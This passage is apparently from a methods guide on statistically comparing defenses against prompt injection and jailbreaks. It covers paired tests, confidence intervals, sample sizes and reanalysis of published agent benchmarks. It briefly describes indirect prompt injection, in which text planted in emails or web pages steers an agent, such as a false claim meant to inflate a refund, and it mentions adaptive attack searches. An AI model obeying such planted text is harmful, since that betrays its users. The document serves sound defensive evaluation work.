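Now suppose the tester runs both defenses again at temperature zero. Two prompts that succeeded only against A now fail against A, and one that failed against both now succeeds against B. A scores 22% and B 18%. Seven prompts succeed only against A and three only against B, so the difference is 4 ± 6.1 points and McNemar's test gives p = 0.34. Only three of the 200 labels changed, but the difference went from borderline to no longer close to significant.

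If defense B, like A, has four prompts that each succeed in half of all runs, the difference between their attack success rates changes by three percentage points or more between two runs about 21% of the time.

The remedy is to repeat the comparison and average the results for each prompt before subtracting. Five sessions might go as follows:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
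| Defense A | 24% | 22% | 25% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Defense B | 17% | 18% | 19% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Difference (points) | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

For these exact prompts, a t interval on the five differences gives 6 ± 2 points, so B clearly lets fewer of them through. For the wider population of such prompts, the interval is about 6 ± 5.9 points, because repeating sessions doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. That interval barely excludes zero, so the evidence that B is better on the wider population is borderline.

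Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two defenses than for estimating a single ASR. Serving noise makes up 5.5% of the variance of defense A's ASR but about 19% of the variance of the paired difference, because pairing has removed most of the variation between prompts and both defenses contribute noise.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap for a single rate also works for the difference between defenses A and B, as long as each resample uses the same prompts for both. A prompt drawn twice counts twice for A and twice for B. Subtracting B's ASR from A's in each resample gives a set of differences, and the confidence interval comes from their spread.

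For the first session, the interval runs from 1 to 13 or 14 points, close to the formula's result. Drawing separate prompts for A and B would break the pairs and give the unpaired interval of about ±11 points.

When a test set has several versions of each request, resampling should draw whole requests, keeping all their versions and the results for both defenses together. McNemar's test is unsuitable for such data because it assumes that the prompts are independent. Miller also gives a formula for this case, which computes the clustered standard error from the difference between the two defenses' scores on each prompt.

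When some variation affects a whole run at once, the bootstrap has to resample whole runs as well as prompts. If the tester ran A and B side by side in each session, the bootstrap should resample whole sessions, so that each run of A stays paired with the run of B that shared its conditions. With only three or five sessions, a t interval on the differences between A and B within each session is more reliable than the bootstrap, but it accounts only for what varied between those sessions.

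### Testing a defense against itself

A tester can measure the noise directly by comparing two runs of defense A, because any difference between runs of the same system is noise. Two runs of A produce about two discordant prompts on average, and their rates differ by at most 2 points 93% of the time. If a new defense beats A by 1 or 2 points in a single run, noise alone could explain the difference. The 7-point difference between A and B is well above this level of noise.

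Comparing two runs of A can also reveal faults in the procedure. If only four prompts are unstable, the runs can't differ by more than 4 points. If they differ by 9, something else has changed, perhaps the judge, the model version or the order of the prompts. The noise floor doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts, so a difference above it may still disappear on another test set.

The two halves of a self-comparison should differ in time and server load as much as the runs of A and B will. If a tester runs A in the afternoon and B at night, any effect of server load becomes part of the measured difference. For example, if A's four unstable prompts succeed only in large batches, an exact copy of A would look 4 points better if run at night, when batches are smaller.

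Interleaving prevents changes in server load from biasing a comparison between two defenses. The tester sends each prompt to both defenses within a short time, in random order. The two responses will still be batched with different requests, but those differences won't systematically favor either defense. Defenses that change the model's weights can't share a batch with the original model, so the tester can instead run two servers with the same hardware, software and schedule of requests.

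The judge should also receive the responses mixed together, with no sign of which defense produced them. If it catches 90% of real successes and counts 5% of failures as successes for both defenses, the measured difference is 85% of the true one, so a measured difference of 7 points would mean a true difference of about 8.2. If its error rates differ between the defenses, part of the measured difference comes from the judge, and neither pairing nor repeated runs will remove it.

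### How many prompts a comparison needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test will find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For McNemar's test at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ is approximately

n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

where ψ is again the discordant share. With 11% discordant prompts, 100 prompts can detect a difference of about 9 points, and detecting 5 points takes about 343. If the true difference between A and B were 7 points, a test with 100 prompts would find it only 56% of the time.

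| Discordant share | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 434 prompts | 155 | Impossible |
| 11% | 957 | 343 | 84 |
| 20% | 1,742 | 626 | 155 |

One cell is impossible because the difference can't exceed the discordant share. An unpaired test of defenses like A and B would need about 1,000 prompts per defense to detect a 5-point difference. A tester can estimate the discordant share from a pilot run or from older results on the same prompts. If prompts are related, n should be the number of independent requests.

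Miller's version of the formula includes repeats. If K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences between prompts, and the σ² terms are the average noise within a prompt. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and very noisy answers, increasing the number of responses per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For A and B, the same increase would lower it only from about 9.3 to 8.5 points, because most of their discordant prompts are stable.

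A test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it finds. With 100 prompts and 11% of them discordant, a difference must be at least about 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference is 3 points, every significant result favoring the better defense will overstate it at least twofold.

### Several defenses, and claims that two are equal

Each extra comparison raises the probability of getting a significant result by chance. If ten independent comparisons involve no real differences, the probability that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Comparing every pair in a table of eight systems takes 28 comparisons.

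Holm's method keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Suppose the tester compares each of five new defenses with an old one and gets p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.35. The first two are below their limits of 0.010 and 0.0125. The third exceeds its limit of 0.0167, so only two differences are significant, although four of the p-values are below 0.05. A tester who names one comparison in advance needs no correction for it.

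When many defenses are compared, the lowest measured ASR is usually below that defense's true ASR. If ten defenses all had a true ASR of 20% and each was tested on a separate set of 100 prompts, the lowest measured ASR would average about 14%. Retesting the defense with the lowest ASR on new prompts gives an estimate without this bias.

Sometimes a tester wants to show that two systems are about equal, such as a low-compute filter and a high-compute one, or a server's standard and batch-invariant modes. A p-value of 0.34 doesn't show this, because a small test often gives a large p-value even when a difference exists. The tester should choose an equivalence margin in advance, the largest difference in either direction that would not matter in practice, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The conventional test uses a 90% interval because it consists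 of two one-sided tests at 5% each.

In the second session of the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 9.2 points. With an equivalence margin of 3 points, the session shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If A and B were equal and 11% of prompts were discordant, the tester would need about 1,050 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points.

### A small difference that pairing reveals

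Published tests of defenses against indirect prompt injection allow a check on real data. In this attack, someone plants text in an email, web page or other source that an AI agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses on 90 cases in simulated office, software and marketplace settings. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute contains a false claim meant to inflate the refund. Each case has about 16 attack texts, and the researchers tested five models on all of them, for 7,165 attacked runs per defense.

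The paper's intervals come from a paired bootstrap over cases, with 10,000 resamples. Each resample keeps all the attacks on a case together and uses the same cases for every defense.

| Defense | What it does | ASR, with 95% interval | Difference from no defense (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% (13.3 to 21.1) | |
| Spotlighting | Marks off the text that tools return | 15.6% (12.0 to 19.4) | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.6) |
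| Progent | Restricts tool calls by a written policy | 15.4% (11.5 to 19.6) | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.6) |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% (7.2 to 13.9) | −6.6 (−8.3 to −5.1) |
| ARGUS | Releases an action only if trusted evidence supports it | 9.8% (6.8 to 13.0) | −7.2 (−9.8 to −4.8) |
| DRIFT-full | Removes suspicious text and checks tool calls | 7.0% (4.9 to 9.4) | −10.1 (−13.2 to −7.0) |
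| DRIFT-iso | Only removes suspicious text | 6.6% (4.8 to 8.5) | −10.4 (−13.3 to −7.8) |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% (0.5 to 2.1) | −15.8 (−19.6 to −12.2) |

Resampling cases widens the interval for a single rate. If all 7,165 runs without a defense were independent, the margin would be ± 0.9 points, but the paper's interval is more than four times as wide. Pairing makes the estimated differences between rates far more precise than the rates themselves. For Spotlighting, the paired interval is ± 0.85 points, while an unpaired one would be about ± 5.4 points.

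Spotlighting's small improvement over no defense is significant, even after correction for seven comparisons, although the two intervals overlap almost completely. Progent's improvement looks slightly larger but is not significant. This may be because Progent's average effect depends on which cases the test contains. Progent lowered the ASR from 14.8% to 6.4% in the office cases but raised it slightly in the other two settings, while Spotlighting lowered it by 1 to 2 points in all three.

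Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of model and defense once, at temperature zero, through Amazon's commercial service Bedrock. The intervals account for noise that affects each case separately, but not for a change in the service between two runs. If such a change shifted the results by one point, it could remove most of Spotlighting's 1.4-point difference. Running the undefended agents twice would show whether shifts of that size occur.

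The table compares each defense only with no defense, so the ranking among the defenses is less certain. CaMeL's interval lies below all the others, so it clearly ranks first. DRIFT-iso leads Sandwich by 3.8 points, which equals the margin of error for an unpaired comparison. That lead probably holds, because the same cases are likely to be difficult for both. The two versions of DRIFT differ by 0.4 points, and ARGUS and Sandwich differ by 0.6, which is too little to rank either pair on these figures.

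CaMeL leads only in ASR. When there was no attack, its agents completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks, which also limits how often they could issue a wrong refund. Undefended agents completed 95.3%, and DRIFT-iso completed 98.0%.

The same bootstrap weakens the claim in the paper's abstract that three kinds of attack succeed more often against undefended agents than text that targets the agent's objective, which is the kind most earlier tests used. The measured differences are 6.2, 4.0 and 3.6 points, but only the first has an interval that excludes zero (2.0 to 10.4). The evidence is stronger under DRIFT-iso, where false claims about the current state of affairs succeeded more often than text aimed at the objective by 9.7 points (5.9 to 14.0), and misleading readings of the data did so by 7.2 points (3.4 to 11.2).

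### Rankings based on a few cases

Percentages from a small test can make it hard to see how few cases separate two defenses. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents, and had a language model write a variant of each with a less common kind of injection. The tested model, GPT-5.6-Luna, resisted all 40 original attacks with or without a defense. On the variants, the ASR was 2.5% with CaMeL and 7.5% with each of two other defenses, a small DeBERTa classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected text, so the gap was equivalent to two of the 40 variants.

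With 40 cases, 2.5% is one success and 7.5% is three. The Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.1% to 13.2% and 1.6% to 20.4%. The paper doesn't give the overlap between defenses, but the counts limit what any overlap could show:

| Comparison on the 40 variants | Successes | Lowest p-value that any overlap allows |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and DeBERTa, or CaMeL and PromptArmor | 1 and 3 | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa and no defense | 3 and 7 | 0.13 |
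| CaMeL and no defense | 1 and 7 | 0.03 |
| CaMeL and MELON, which compares the agent's behavior on two versions of the task | 1 and 8 | 0.016 |

Five configurations of the same model make ten pairs, so Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be 0.005 or less before any difference counts as significant. None of the differences in ASR can meet that threshold. CaMeL's lead over MELON is the best supported, and it would be significant if it were the only comparison the tester had planned.

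The difference in usefulness between DeBERTa and PromptArmor is well supported. They have the same ASR, but agents completed 16 of the 40 tasks with DeBERTa and 36 with PromptArmor. Even the least favorable overlap between the two sets of completed tasks gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The evidence that the variants are harder to resist than the originals is also fairly good, since seven variant attacks and no original attacks succeeded against the undefended model (p = 0.016). However, Chang and colleagues chose this model partly because it had resisted every original attack, and a model chosen for a perfect score may do slightly worse on a second run.

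Larger tests can have the same problem when attacks rarely succeed. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore instructions in untrusted data. They calculated the published Clopper–Pearson intervals for their main results from rounded percentages and sample sizes. On WASP, a web-browsing test with 84 attacked cases, attackers fully reached their goal in two cases (2.4%) with the original Llama 3.3 70B, one (1.2%) with an older defense called SecAlign, and none with Meta-SecAlign. The interval for zero out of 84 extends to 4.3%, so we can't rank the three models from this result.

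On AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases, the ASR was 0% for SecAlign and 1.9% for Meta-SecAlign, with Clopper–Pearson intervals of 0% to 0.4% and about 1.1% to 3.0%. These intervals are too narrow because the cases combine only 97 user tasks with several injected tasks each. If each user task counted as one observation, the upper limit for zero successes would be 3.7%. SecAlign's lower rate probably reflects a real difference, but its agent completed only 6.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

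### Attacks fitted to each defense

Pairing is weaker when the attacker adapts to each defense, because a separate search then produces the attack prompts for each one and only the original requests are shared. In one such test, an attack that optimizes a string of characters succeeded on 47.1% of 208 requests against Meta-SecAlign's 70B model and 53.8% against SecAlign's. The unpaired interval for the difference is 6.7 ± 9.6 points. A paired interval would exclude zero only if fewer than about a quarter of the requests had different outcomes, which can't be determined from the published rates. On the 8B models, the rates were 20.7% and 28.8%, a difference of 8.2 ± 8.3 points. Meta-SecAlign had the lower rate in both comparisons, but neither difference is significant without pairing. The search ran only once per request, so the test can't show how much a second search would change the rates.

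Other differences are too large for chance to explain. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B with a different objective and stronger simulated attacks. An adaptive search with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded on 7 of 80 AgentDojo cases against SecPO (8.8%) and on 63 of the same 80 against Meta-SecAlign (78.8%). The Clopper–Pearson intervals are 3.6% to 17.2% for SecPO and about 68% to 87% for Meta-SecAlign, and the ranking holds however many of the successful cases the two defenses share.

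The same paper's comparison with a commercial model is much weaker. On 1,838 cases from DTaP-Bench, another test of agents, SecPO's ASR was 7.6%, which Chen and colleagues note is below the 8.1% that the benchmark's developers reported for Claude Opus 4.6. With about that many cases for each model, the unpaired margin on the difference is ± 1.7 points. The two models also ran in different agent programs, so the half-point difference gives no reason to rank one above the other.

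A confidence interval for an ASR applies only to the attack used to measure it. AgentDojo's fixed attack had an ASR of 2.2% against Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen3.6-27B, with Clopper–Pearson limits of about 1.4% and 3.4%. The adaptive search had an ASR of 78.8% against the same model. Part of the increase comes from counting a case as a success if any of 800 attempts works, but no interval around the 2.2% could have predicted the increase. Meta-SecAlign's advantage over the undefended model also nearly disappeared. The fixed attack succeeded 26.9% of the time against the undefended model, which made Meta-SecAlign look far safer, but the adaptive search succeeded in 65 of 80 cases against the undefended model and 63 of 80 against Meta-SecAlign.

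SecPO's measured ASR also depends on the attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, while the adaptive one succeeded in 8.8% of cases, and a stronger search might raise that rate again. Testers can make the ASR estimate for a given attack as precise as they like by adding prompts and repeats, but they have to test stronger attacks to learn how much protection remains against them.

### A model reporting row

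Miller suggests publishing the difference between two models with its standard error, its interval and the correlation between their scores. A safety test also needs to state what the repeats redrew and how the server ran. Turned on its side, a row for the five invented sessions of A and B could read as follows:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ASR | A 24.0%, B 18.0%; share of responses that the judge labels successful |
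| n | 100 saved attack prompts, the same for both defenses |
| Clusters | 100 unrelated requests, one prompt each |
| Attack | Name and version; one search with a stated seed and number of attempts; not adapted to either defense |
| Repeats | 5 per prompt and defense at temperature zero; redrew the server load and the order of requests, but not the attack prompts |
| Paired difference | 6.0 points, 95% interval 0.1 to 11.9 |
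| Interval method | Paired standard error of the prompt averages, for the wider population of prompts |
| Noise floor | A against itself: standard deviation of 1.4 points between single runs |
| Judge | Name and version, temperature zero, each distinct text labeled once; catches 90% of real successes and flags 5% of failures, from human labels on both defenses |
| Serving stack | Program and version, type and number of processors, number format |
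| Batch setting | Batch-invariant mode off; 1 to 64 requests at once; A and B interleaved |
| Comparisons | One, chosen in advance |

For a commercial service, the tester can replace the serving entries with the provider, the model version, and the dates and times of the runs. The tester can also include a table of labels for every prompt, defense and repeat, so that someone who later tests a third defense on the same prompts can compute its paired differences from A and B without rerunning either.
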